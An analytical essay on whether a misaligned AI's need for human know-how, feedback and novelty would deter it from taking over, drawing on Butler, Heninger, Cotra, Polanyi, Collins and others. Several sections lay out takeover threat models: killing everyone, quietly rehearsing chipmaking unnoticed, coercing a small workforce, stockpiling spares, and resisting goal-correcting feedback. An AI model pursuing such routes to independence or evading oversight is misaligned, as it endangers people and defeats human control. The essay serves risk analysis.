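# Human knowledge as a restraint on a misaligned AI

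## What it means for an AI to need human knowledge

Some writers on AI risk have asked whether an AI system's dependence on people would restrain it if it did not care about them at all. The question arises for a system that could seize power over human society but still lacks knowledge that people have. Suppose such a system plans well, writes its own software and could break into most of the world's computers. The chips it runs on last about five to seven years, according to an estimate by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, and the engineers who know how to make replacements keep much of that knowledge in their heads. The system also reads the results of experiments that scientists run, and developers train it on the judgements of raters, whom companies pay to grade a model's answers. If the system took power and these people died or stopped working, it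 would lose whatever knowledge they had not yet passed on. Does that give it a reason to leave human society intact, and how strong a reason?

### Terms

A misaligned AI acts on goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes misalignment from plain failure with the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market. If the system misjudges a share price, it has failed but is not misaligned, because it was pursuing the goal its designers intended. Misalignment is more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation. It can arise because training captures only part of what developers want. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers optimising a model to predict the next word when they want a product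 that gives accurate and helpful information.

Whether a misaligned AI is dangerous depends largely on how misaligned it is. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned on the usual definitions but would threaten nobody. The worry is about systems that could better achieve their goals if they, rather than people, ran the world.

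In a takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the world against people's will, whether or not people survive. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, excludes power that AIs gain by trading with people, in deals that the AIs largely keep. Disempowerment means that people lose control over their own future, which can happen without mass death or a seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how it could happen as institutions replace people with machines in one function after another. Extinction means that every human being is dead. Greenblatt roughly guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation and carry a 25% chance of extinction, so by his estimate a takeover would be more likely to leave survivors than not.

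An agent has an instrumental reason to do something when doing it serves some other goal. The main argument for fearing misaligned AI relies on such reasons. Carlsmith argues that power helps with almost any goal, so a system with bad goals will tend to have an incentive to get power. The argument from dependence applies the same reasoning to information and reaches a more comforting conclusion. Information also helps with almost any goal, so if people are the source of it, an AI has a reason to look after them even if it has no affection for them. The argument doesn't require an AI to have feelings. It can start from the view of preferences that the philosopher Aydin Mohseni (2026) takes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, where a system's preferences are a summary of what it reliably does.

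Other reasons can outweigh an instrumental one, though. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that some means would make an agent more likely to reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue that means. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. Thorstad uses this distinction against the argument that AIs will seek power, but it is an equally strong objection to the argument that they will protect people. Showing that a working human society would be useful to an AI does not show that the AI would preserve one, let alone that it would make large sacrifices to do so.

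### Heads and hands

Informational dependence is an AI's need for what people know, judge or discover. Physical dependence is its need for their bodily work, such as repairing power lines or running chip factories. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra includes both when she defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that needs no "cognitive or physical inputs from human labor". Either need could end before the other. An AI that understood a power grid perfectly but had no robots would need only physical work from the line workers. Even with superb robots, an AI might still need people's knowledge of how to do the work. AI Impacts observes that most people have hands that can do everything hands do, but they still have to learn each trade. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, skill that people use but have not written down and usually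 pass on by practice.

Information passes from people to an AI through three channels: new knowledge and culture, feedback, and experiments.

People find things out, invent things and change how they live, and an AI can learn from them by reading what they write or watching what they do. Some of what it learns is new only to the AI, like the chip engineer's unwritten know-how, and some is new to everybody. In *AI Needs Us?*, Tom Dekan imagines a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, with a decent model of the world economy. A small human invention or cultural shift then makes the model inaccurate. However good the model was, the AI would have had to keep watching real people to catch the change.

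Human feedback consists of the ratings, corrections, grading criteria and examples that people supply to train or test an AI. A rater who compares two summaries of a medical paper, and marks one down because it leaves out a side effect, passes on a judgement that the model may not have had. Nick Vincent argues in *Each Instance of "AI Utility" Stems from Some Human Act(s)* that whenever AI is useful to somebody, at least some of that usefulness stems from a prior human act of recording information. But once a ranking has been saved, it can still be used after the person who made it has died. A misaligned AI would also have reasons both to want feedback and to avoid it. Developers use feedback to correct a system's goals, and an AI generally has an instrumental reason to keep the goals it has. It would therefore want human judgement only for other purposes, such as training a successor to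 write better code.

An AI's informational dependence on humans is hard to separate from its physical dependence in experiments. A chemist who pipettes a sample is doing manual work that a robot arm might do as well. When the same chemist notices that the mixture has gone cloudy and decides that this is worth a week's work, they contribute observation and judgement, which a better arm would not replace. Patients in a drug trial need neither skill nor judgement, but the trial depends on their bodies, whose responses nobody can yet compute.

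An AI's need for people as test subjects does not make those people safe. Thorstad quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an AI meant to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Thorstad doubts that a capable system would interpret an instruction so crudely, and the doubt seems fair. Still, the AI in the thought experiment depends on people for information more than almost any other imaginable system, and it harms them because of that dependence.

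### Butler's letter

The idea that machines might spare people because they need them is older than the computer. Samuel Butler, later known for the satirical novel *Erewhon*, spent four years in New Zealand as a young man and got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, Butler first worked through the theory in a dialogue for The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in late 1862. On 13 June 1863 the paper published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed Cellarius.

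Butler proposed that machines evolve much as animals do, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection, and that over the ages they will succeed people as the dominant form of life. People will then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler expected this domestication to be fairly comfortable. He argued that people generally treat their animals kindly because they depend on them, and that "it is reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly" because they will depend on us. To support this, he asked readers to imagine that every animal in Great Britain except man had died and that all foreign trade had stopped. The loss of human life would be terrible, he argued, and machines without people would fare as badly or worse.

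Butler's machines need people almost entirely for physical work. People feed them, repair them, bury them and deliver their young. The closest Butler comes to describing a need for human knowledge is a passing mention of physicians who know the machines' constitutions thoroughly.

Butler also limited how long machines would depend on people, though not quite consistently. At one point in the letter, Butler writes that the breeding of machines will always be done by people. A few lines later, people are indispensable only until machines can reproduce by themselves, which Butler thought remote but possible, since people stood to gain by bringing it about. The prospect of kind treatment did not reassure Butler, who ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately.

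Butler's comparison with livestock is weaker than he suggested. A farmer's dependence on sheep protects the flock and the pasture, but it doesn't save any particular sheep from slaughter. Butler answered that machines cannot eat people, but that rules out only one way of using people up.

The letter grew into the chapters on machines in *Erewhon* (1872). *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that the computing pioneer Alan Turing cited that book the one time he wrote about machines taking control. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) begin from the conjecture and make it conditional on continued dependence.

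### The argument in premises

Replace Butler's feeding and mending with information, and the argument runs as follows.

1. To reach its goals, the AI needs information that it does not have.
2. People supply that information.
3. Nothing else supplies it as cheaply, counting delay as well as cost.
4. The supply comes from a working society, and a few people could not keep it up.
5. A takeover would damage the supply.
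6. The AI knows all this and plans far enough ahead to act on it.

As long as all six premises hold, the AI has an instrumental reason not to take power, or at least not to take it in a way that stops society from working.

Dekan assumes that a superintelligent AI wants to learn as much as it can, which is the easiest way to establish that it needs information. Few goals create such an open-ended need. An AI that wanted to build many copies of some object would need only the information that helped it build them, and might eventually have enough.

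One of the two main replies is that the need would soon end, which denies premise 3. Its proponents can grant that people are the easiest source to use today and hold that AI systems will before long do their own research, run their own laboratories and learn the trade knowledge that engineers now keep in their heads. Mohseni's argument against relying on mutual need depends on a similar claim, that people lose leverage as AI grows more capable. Leverage is what one side can withhold from the other, or the harm it can impose, if they do not agree. Mohseni acknowledges that this is an assumption, not a result of the model, and that new tasks for people might keep appearing, so the dependence need not end.

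The other main reply is that an AI that has taken power would need only a small controlled workforce, which it could keep working by force, pay or deception. This denies premise 4. It also weakens premise 5, because a takeover that keeps the right people working does rather little damage. AI Impacts considers a version in which the AI enslaves or persuades the people with the relevant skills until it has gained those skills itself. It answers that these people are scattered across the world, which makes them harder to win over than a small group of the AI's choosing. This version combines the two main replies, since the workforce only has to keep things running until the AI has learned the work.

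Premise 5 also has a weakness, because a takeover need not look like a war. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep robust control while still relying on people for key physical tasks, and that they could get some of the infrastructure they needed by manipulating or coercing people, perhaps in secret. People in laboratories and universities might hardly notice such a takeover, in which case they would keep supplying information much as before.

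AI Impacts concedes that a system without long-term goals might not care whether its chips fail in six years. But such a system would also have less reason to seize power. Long-term goals are largely what make a misaligned AI dangerous, and they also give it a reason to care that it depends on humans. An AI with such goals could still underestimate that dependence, because tacit knowledge is hard to see from outside. It could read every manual in a chip factory and plan carefully for the distant future without knowing what the manuals leave out.

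### Lives, society and freedom

Dependence might protect human lives, a working society or human freedom, and the six premises do not support all of these equally.

Survival is the easiest thing for human knowledge to secure, because an AI that needs anything people know has a reason to keep some of them alive, though not everyone. Their lives can also be very bare. Greenblatt describes an AI whose industrial expansion boils the oceans while it keeps people alive in a shelter. That AI spares them out of faint concern rather than need, but an AI that needed human knowledge could similarly keep a few thousand specialists in a compound.

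Premise 4 extends the argument's protection from the compound to a working society, including the schools that train the next engineers and the supply chains that feed them. Even with that premise, a society can work without being pleasant to live in. Mohseni's model separates the share of resources that sustains human labour and institutions from the share that would leave people as well off as they were before AI. An AI that cares nothing for people has reason to provide only the first share.

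The argument offers the least protection for human freedom. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales divides disempowerment into domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to make decent lives for themselves; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. An AI that needed a working society would have reason to avoid widespread incapacitation, because people who cannot find food do little research. It would have no such reason to avoid disenfranchisement, because laboratories can run well in a country where nobody votes. It might even use domination to get the information it needed.

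The argument needs a seventh premise to support a conclusion about freedom, namely that people who cannot choose their work or speak their minds find out less. Something like that may be true, but needing people has often not been enough to ensure that they are treated decently. Kulveit and colleagues point out that economies and states have always relied on human participation, and that this reliance gave people some influence and brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. Yet the same societies seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while they relied on people for everything they did.

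## The case that practical know-how would protect the people who hold it

An AI has a more direct reason to protect chip engineers than to protect most other people, because it runs on what they make. Jeffrey Heninger argued from this dependence in a 2023 AI Impacts post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative artificial intelligence). The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could look like everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. Heninger replied that both sides can lose a conflict. If everybody died tomorrow, today's AI systems would run for a while and then stop for lack of power and spare parts.

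### A gamble on untested skills

The argument starts from the fact that the equipment an AI depends on wears out. People run the power plants that supply data centres with electricity, and somebody has to make replacements for the countless parts of the system that break. The processors wear out too, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, which is spread around the world and has only a few key firms at each step. Heninger calls much of the knowledge along this chain "local and illegible". Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

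Heninger argues that an AI that has never done this work cannot be sure that it can, not that it could never learn. To be confident, it would have to try every part of the chain itself. If it kills the engineers first, its future depends on skills it has never used, and it has nobody to ask when a machine produces only scrap. Heninger compares such an AI to a person who commits murder-suicide. People do sometimes commit it, so the danger is real, but it is not a way to gain lasting power.

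How bad the gamble is depends on what the AI would risk by waiting, and Heninger says little about that. Let *f* be the chance that the AI fails to rebuild its supply of chips in time after killing everybody. Let *w* be the chance that it permanently loses its opportunity by waiting until it has practised. An AI that cares only about the very long run does better to wait whenever *f* is larger than *w*. If it were 90% sure that it could rebuild, *f* would be 10%, so it would wait if *w* were 2% and strike if *w* were 30%. The argument therefore works only if *f* is fairly large, rather than just above zero, and that depends on how hard it is to learn a trade when everyone who knew it is dead.

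### What paper leaves out

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts by observing that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can balance without being able to explain how, and may even believe a wrong explanation. A medical student can memorise the symptoms of every disease and still be unable to diagnose one until they have practised at the bedside under a teacher. Polanyi thought such skills could be studied. Filming a worker can reveal some of what the worker does, but a learner still has to discover the knack of putting the movements together, which the teacher cannot put into words.

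Recognising a face is another of Polanyi's examples of tacit knowledge, and computers now do it well after training on photographs, although nobody wrote down the rules. A machine can therefore acquire tacit knowledge, but it needs practice or examples, and in chipmaking the engineers have most of both.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case in which written instructions failed. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anybody who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the design reached seven British laboratories, interviewing people at each one and at the North American laboratories involved. Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. They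 learned through visits and telephone calls, or by taking on somebody who already knew how. When a journal later printed unusually full instructions, including the manufacturers' part numbers, one American laboratory began by phoning the authors. After the call it decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

Some of this was ordinary secrecy, because the laboratories competed. One member of the Canadian team told Collins that a published article shows you have built the thing but never enables anyone else to build it. An AI that could read everybody's files would get past the secrecy. It would have more trouble with what the builders themselves had not noticed. One laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, an electrical property that people then thought quite insignificant, and a visitor from the Canadian laboratory spotted this only from experience. Another group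 built what they thought was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

Collins also reports facts that would support an AI's confidence that it could manage without the people who hold the know-how. For one model of laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked, which suggests that a learner without teachers may sometimes find an easier method than theirs. Collins accepts that somebody could reinvent the device without reading anything, and notes that two other laboratories were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version.

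It can also take much longer than six months. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes Russian measurements of how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses its energy. Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat them, even though the Russians were alive throughout and could have shown them how. Collins attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge.

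Chipmaking is a less secretive test case, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced chips, has been moving its own methods to its own factories in Arizona. TSMC could have sent every manual it had, but it also moved people. According to AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022) (a "fab" is a chip factory), hundreds of American recruits went to Taiwan from April 2021 for 12 to 18 months of training, so that they could bring the know-how back. TSMC still delayed full production from 2024 to 2025. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) attributes the delay to labour problems, including a shortage of people skilled enough to install the advanced equipment. Sohail's *TSMC's Arizona Plant Is Sending Engineers In Batches To Taiwan* describes further groups going to learn newer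 processes, and TSMC's *Process Integration & Yield Enhancement Managers* (2026), a job advertisement for the Phoenix site, requires even managers with eight years in the industry to train in Taiwan.

But the transfer worked. By October 2024, the Arizona plant was producing a larger share of usable chips than comparable plants in Taiwan, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the first factory is now increasing production and contributing to profits. So the know-how Heninger has in mind can be transferred within a few years when the people who have it are available to teach. We can't tell from the Arizona factories how long it would take without them.

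Clever people have misjudged this kind of work before. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who study tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons work, recount in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner tried to talk Edward Teller out of going to the Los Alamos laboratory, on the grounds that an atomic bomb would be too simple to design. The work eventually took thousands of people, and much of it was engineering whose difficulty the physicists had not foreseen. Reading can take people quite far with the design. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American government experiment in which three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons set out to design one from unclassified sources, without having to build it. An AI that had only read about chipmaking would be in their position, and it could easily underestimate the rest of the work, as Wigner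 did.

### If the chip workforce vanished

In his Asterisk conversation with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, imagined that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving behind the machines, the textbooks and the rest of humanity. He thinks it quite possible that the remaining people would need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan look after very specific things, such as the settings that keep a particular machine from developing a particular fault, and Lee expects many other industries are like this.

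The thought experiment separates know-how from labour unusually well, since the survivors still have billions of pairs of hands and plenty of good physicists, and lack only what the missing workers knew. An AI that had killed everybody would lack the hands too, though it might read and reason much faster than the survivors. Lee's "decades" is a guess, and Heninger gives a processor five to seven years. If both figures are right, the AI would have to relearn the trade several times faster than people could, or make its old chips last longer.

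Cotra gives two answers. First, AI systems would already have the knowledge, because developers would have trained them on it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Companies would do this because automating a Taiwanese technician's job is profitable. Second, AI systems may become so good at learning that they don't need such training. Faced with an unfamiliar task, they would search the textbooks, do the task badly at first and improve by trial and error.

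Lee questioned whether automating the factories would pay. A company would save some thousands of salaries, but he was not sure the factories would run much faster, and he supposed that they had already automated most of their routine tasks. The remaining work consists of fixing machines at night and knowing things that are hard to write down. Clara Collier, their interviewer, pointed out that a lack of trained people comes up whenever Americans discuss bringing chipmaking home. Cotra added that AI companies were already straining TSMC's capacity, so whoever could staff new factories with machines would gain a great deal. Lee agreed that people would push for this, and they have since gained more reason to. In November 2026, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Community colleges rush to expand semiconductor training* that experts expect acute shortages of chip workers in five states,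 including Arizona and Texas.

Cotra's first answer therefore seems sound for the best-known jobs in the chain, but it is weaker further upstream. Collier asked about the many thousands of components that go into chipmaking, where nobody has much incentive to train an AI on one firm's peculiar process. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn these processes from very broad training, much as language models learned both essay writing and coding. That may happen, but a supply chain stops when any essential part of it stops, and training guided by profit would leave gaps in the parts that few people think about.

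The second answer would have to fill those gaps, and the laser builders' experience shows how it might succeed or fail. Some of them found shortcuts, but one group copied a working laser and never learned why its copy didn't work. An AI could run more trials than they did and would not get discouraged. It could not speed up the trials, since a test on a production line takes as long as the line takes to run. Simulation would help where the AI already understood the process. It would help much less with something like the transformer, because whoever builds a simulation leaves out details they think are insignificant.

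### Whether people would notice a rehearsal

Heninger considers the objection that a careful AI would test its skills before it killed anyone, and answers that people would notice the tests. He argues that it seems very difficult to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but it should be much easier to see whether it is manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid. He also considers whether people might ask for such a test themselves, for instance by having an AI design von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves. He thinks anyone would recognise this request as dangerous.

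Lee makes a similar argument about weapons. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Understanding AI, he imagined an AI with a trillion dollars that wanted to build a robot army in secret. A large factory would need a permit, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would figure out what they were building, and some would report it. If the AI chose a deserted island, it would first have to build ports and airports, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small workshops around the world might go unnoticed, but they could not produce the heavy equipment needed for a global war. A chip factory would be hard to hide for most of the same reasons.

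But an AI has to hide its practice only if people would object to it, and Cotra's first answer implies that they would pay for it. Suppose a chipmaker trains a model to tune its etching machines. The model practises on real equipment while the company's best engineers correct its mistakes. Anybody can see this happening, and it looks like a firm dealing with a labour shortage. Heninger's reply is good against an AI that practises secretly for its own purposes, but it has very little force when the AI's owners want it to practise.

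Commercial practice might still not test the whole chain without people. A model could run a factory for years without finding out that a technician was making a small adjustment every morning. To find such dependencies, it would have to keep everyone away and see what broke, from the mines to the data centres, and that would be conspicuous. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood*, an essay by someone who had worked on Google's data-centre hardware, makes a case close to Heninger's and proposes watching for roughly this kind of test. The warning sign would be a fully automated data centre that kept running without a global supply chain. Until one exists, the essay suggests counting how often data centres, long-distance optical networks and power plants need a person to step in, as a rough measure of the risk an AI would run by doing without people.

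Easy detection also has a drawback for people. If they would probably catch an AI practising, then *w* is high, which makes the untested gamble look better by comparison. An AI that could comfortably carry on as it was would neither practise nor gamble, but one that expected its developers to replace it within the year might gamble.

### The problem from the AI's side

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes criticized Heninger's post in a comment at AI Impacts. Byrnes accepts that a power-seeking AI would need the Earth to stay hospitable to people for more than zero days, and thinks how many more is an interesting question. But he complains that Heninger makes no effort to think "from the AI's perspective", as someone trying to solve these problems would. Byrnes thinks that Heninger therefore misses obvious partial mitigations and overstates the difficulties.

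A follow-up comment suggests starting with a human who has the sort of influence that people might hand to AI systems in the next decade or two, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what they could do to help an AI keep running without people. They could buy more spare chips than the company needs, fund a robotics supplier, or pay engineers near retirement to explain their work on camera as they do it. A board would probably take all of this for good management.

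Spare parts could make an AI's hardware last considerably longer. A commenter on the data-centre essay points out that silicon chips are the hardest parts of a computer to make but also among the less likely to fail. Fans, capacitors and spinning disks tend to fail first, and most of those are simpler to replace. The commenter suggests keeping much of the equipment switched off in reserve. If idle chips barely age, an AI that ran a quarter of its chips at a time could make them last about 24 years instead of six, which begins to overlap with Lee's decades. But it would have only a quarter of the computing power for its relearning, and it would still need electricity throughout.

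Byrnes's criticism weakens Heninger's stronger claims, such as that killing everybody "is suicide" for the AI, more than it weakens his underlying advice to prepare first. One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that an AI able to kill everyone instantly would surely have secured its independence already. Heninger could agree, since his warning concerns an AI that has not yet done so. Another reader doubted that people have any knowledge that a future AI could not recover, provided it knew the knowledge had existed and could see and handle things as well as people do. But that reader still expected an AI's easiest and quickest route to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations.

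None of this helps against an AI that fails to see that it depends on people. A third LessWrong reader imagined a crude system that seizes a large share of the world's computers and power supply because it is acting out the part of an evil AI. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to call the right people, and nobody answers. Its mistake destroys it and also kills a great many people.

For an AI that does see it, the argument gives only a reason to wait. In a reply quoted in the data-centre essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called an earlier version of the essay's case a good argument against "suddenly killing humans" but not against "gradually automating away all humans". Likewise, if Heninger's argument is sound, the chip engineers' know-how gives an AI a reason to spare them, and the people who keep them fed and supplied, only until the AI has done the engineers' work itself and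 seen it succeed.

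## The case that human society is worth keeping as a source of new information

Some writers have argued that an AI would keep people alive to study them and see what they come up with, because it could not learn in advance what people will discover, write or quarrel about in fifty years. If they are right, this might protect people for far longer than their know-how would. An AI could in principle learn everything that today's chip engineers know and then no longer need them, whereas a living society keeps producing new things.

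### Why a model might not replace people

In *AI Needs Us?*, Dekan starts from the saying that the map is not the territory. A street map leaves out the cracks in the pavement, and an AI's model of humanity likewise leaves out detail. But any model does this, including a model of a gravel pit, so Dekan needs a reason why a model would be a worse substitute for people than for gravel.

He looks for one in Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given piece of data and then stops. A string of a million digits in which 0 and 1 alternate has very low complexity, because the instruction "print 01 500,000 times" produces it in a couple of dozen characters. A list of a million coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly has no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program has to contain the list and is about as long. Nearly all strings are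 like this, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, because there are too few short programs to print them all. For a random string of *n* binary digits, the chance that a program at least *c* digits shorter than the string will print it is below 2<sup>−*c*</sup>. For *c* = 10, that is less than one in a thousand. Dekan suggests that a record of every moment and thought in a human life may be as hard to shorten as the coin tosses.

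Dekan also uses Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that for some processes, the only way to learn their state after a million steps is to run all million. He treats this as much the same limit, but the consequences differ. Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, has a very short description even where nobody can predict a pattern without running it. If human society were like that, an AI could run it on a computer and would not need the original, but if society has no short description, the AI would first have to collect an enormous amount of data about actual people.

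Chaos makes the data harder to collect. Dekan cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculations that predicting a billiard ball's ninth collision requires allowing for the gravitational pull of somebody standing beside the table, and that predicting the 56th requires accounting for every elementary particle in the universe. If human affairs are nearly as sensitive, even an excellent simulation would soon diverge from the people it simulated.

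So part of the argument works. An AI that wants to know exactly what these particular people will do has to keep them alive and watch. Greater intelligence would not help it much, because it lacks precise data about the present.

Dekan takes a further objection to simulation from the novelist Iain M. Banks. Simulated people detailed enough to be accurate might be conscious, and switching them off would then kill them. That might stop an AI with scruples, but an AI that does not care about real people has no obvious reason to care about simulated ones.

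### Incompressible and valuable

Random coin tosses are as hard to compress as any data, but nobody would preserve a coin-tossing machine for its output. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the shortest program that produces the data, and most of that information may not be worth knowing. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which counts only the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. A photograph of an animal contains plenty of structure. Shuffling its pixels makes them much harder to predict but leaves almost nothing to learn.

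Human society presumably has a great deal of structure, so epiplexity suits Dekan's conclusion better than the measure he chose. But Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity does not measure whether what an observer learns will help with a particular task, so it cannot establish that the structure is useful. Their work also weakens the argument from chaos. An observer who cannot predict the exact state of a chaotic system can still learn how often each kind of state occurs. Forecasters cannot predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next April, but they know how wet Paris usually is in April. An AI might need only this kind of knowledge about people.

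Dekan replies that statistics fail on rare events, such as the invention that disrupts his imagined AI's model of the economy. That failure matters only while there is a human economy to predict, and an AI that had killed everyone would not have one. Much of what is worth knowing about people matters only because they are around to help or get in the way.

One reader who commented on the essay suggested that this knowledge could remain useful to an AI after humans are gone. The AI might expect to meet other AIs in space and want to predict how they and the civilisations that built them would behave. It could simulate such civilisations, using real people to calibrate the simulations, but the reader pointed out that it would no longer need people once the calibration was done. Dekan doubts that the calibration could succeed, because he thinks humanity is too complex for an AI to simulate perfectly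 without real people. The reader replied with a different reason for keeping people, which is that even a workable simulation needs to be checked against the original. How much checking the AI would do depends on how accurate it needs the simulation to be.

Another reader objected that the digits of pi never end either, and that the only way to learn more of them is to keep computing. By Dekan's reasoning, a truly advanced AI would build ever larger computers to do this, and it could use the atoms in our bodies to build them. The reader complained that the argument "doesn't say anything about priorities". Dekan answered that a superintelligent AI must value learning about things of increasing complexity, and that humanity is more complex than pi. This is true by Kolmogorov's measure, since a short program can print the digits of pi indefinitely, but a long enough recording of radio static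 is more complex than humanity by the same measure.

Another comment seems to me the most damaging to the argument, because it grants that an AI would love complexity and novelty. An AI could make things that interest it more than anything that merely happens to exist. Nobody designed humanity to be interesting to a superintelligence, so from its point of view we may be in the same position as rocks. Computation can produce new things worth learning. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned from the rules alone to play board games better than any person. Dekan could fairly reply that an AI would learn little about people by playing against itself, but the objection requires only that the AI would rather study something else.

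### Curiosity as a goal

Dekan gives two motives for learning without separating them. He supposes that a superintelligent AI has already achieved most of its instrumental goals, so it may have little left to do but learn, and he adds that knowledge gives power. A post on the forum LessWrong, *maximal curiousity is not useful*, distinguishes the two with the example of a child who loves dinosaurs. The child doesn't expect to use what he learns about them, whereas most people want most information because it helps them get something else.

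When an agent wants information only as a means, the information is worth no more than the improvement it makes to the agent's decisions. Suppose an AI has to choose between two reactor designs, one of which will produce 10 units more than the other, and a human experiment would reveal which. If the AI has no idea, it loses 5 units on average by choosing blindly, so the result is worth 5 units to it. If it is already 99% sure, the result is worth only 0.1. An AI of this kind needs people less as it becomes surer of its plans, whereas an AI that wanted knowledge for its own sake would still value what it could learn from them.

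Elon Musk hopes to build the second kind. In July 2023, when his company xAI was new, Fortune (2023) reported his theory that a "maximally curious" AI would probably be the safest, because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought humanity more interesting than all the solar system's other planets, moons and asteroids combined. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see where humanity goes. If it eliminated people, he said, it would gain a tiny number of extra robots, all identical, and lose "the information associated with humanity".

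The host, Dwarkesh Patel, observed that people try to understand the universe without trying to spread chimpanzees across it. Musk replied that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees. Patel then asked why an AI would not prefer whatever it could turn us into. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot are less interesting than humanity. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why the AI would not make its robots different from one another. He also complains that being more interesting than rocks means little when the AI could choose anything.

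Musk's point about the resources people use is better than his point about rocks. To be worth keeping, people only have to be more interesting than whatever the AI could make with those resources. If the AI prefers variety to more of the same, keeping one inhabited planet would add variety and use only a small share of what it has. If it wants as much interest as possible from every kilogram and joule, it will take the planet apart unless people are the best use of it. Both kinds of AI could be described as curious, so that description isn't enough to tell us which kind an AI would be.

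Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, gives a precise version of the idea in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). He proposes rewarding an AI for each bit it saves by finding a better way to compress what it has observed. Such an AI would be bored by a dark room, where there is nothing left to learn, and by white noise such as radio static, which has no pattern to learn. But it would also lose interest in a subject as its progress slowed. If a new theory shortens the AI's records of human history from 1,000 gigabytes to 700, the AI is rewarded for saving 300 gigabytes. If the next theory saves only 2, history has become dull. The AI also loses interest when it could make faster progress elsewhere for the same effort.

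Schmidhuber accepts this consequence. In *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (The Hindu, 2017), he predicts that AIs will be extremely interested in people "as long as they don't understand life and civilisation", and later much more interested in one another. He is cheerful about this because he expects AIs to move into space, where there is far more sunlight. He adds that people are much smarter than frogs and there are still lots of frogs, but he concedes that people have exterminated many species by accident.

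New human inventions could keep providing the reward, but only if they came fast enough for a system that might read a year's worth of human writing in an afternoon.

Curiosity can also harm the thing it is about. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies rarely benefit. Researchers have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then returned to less pleasant experiments once they knew. An AI might likewise let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. An AI that wants to know everything can also get closer to that goal by reducing how much there is to know. Alexander imagines one that has learned to value knowing where every atom in the solar system is, and would therefore find an empty solar system ideal. Mowshowitz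 similarly argues that Musk's question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

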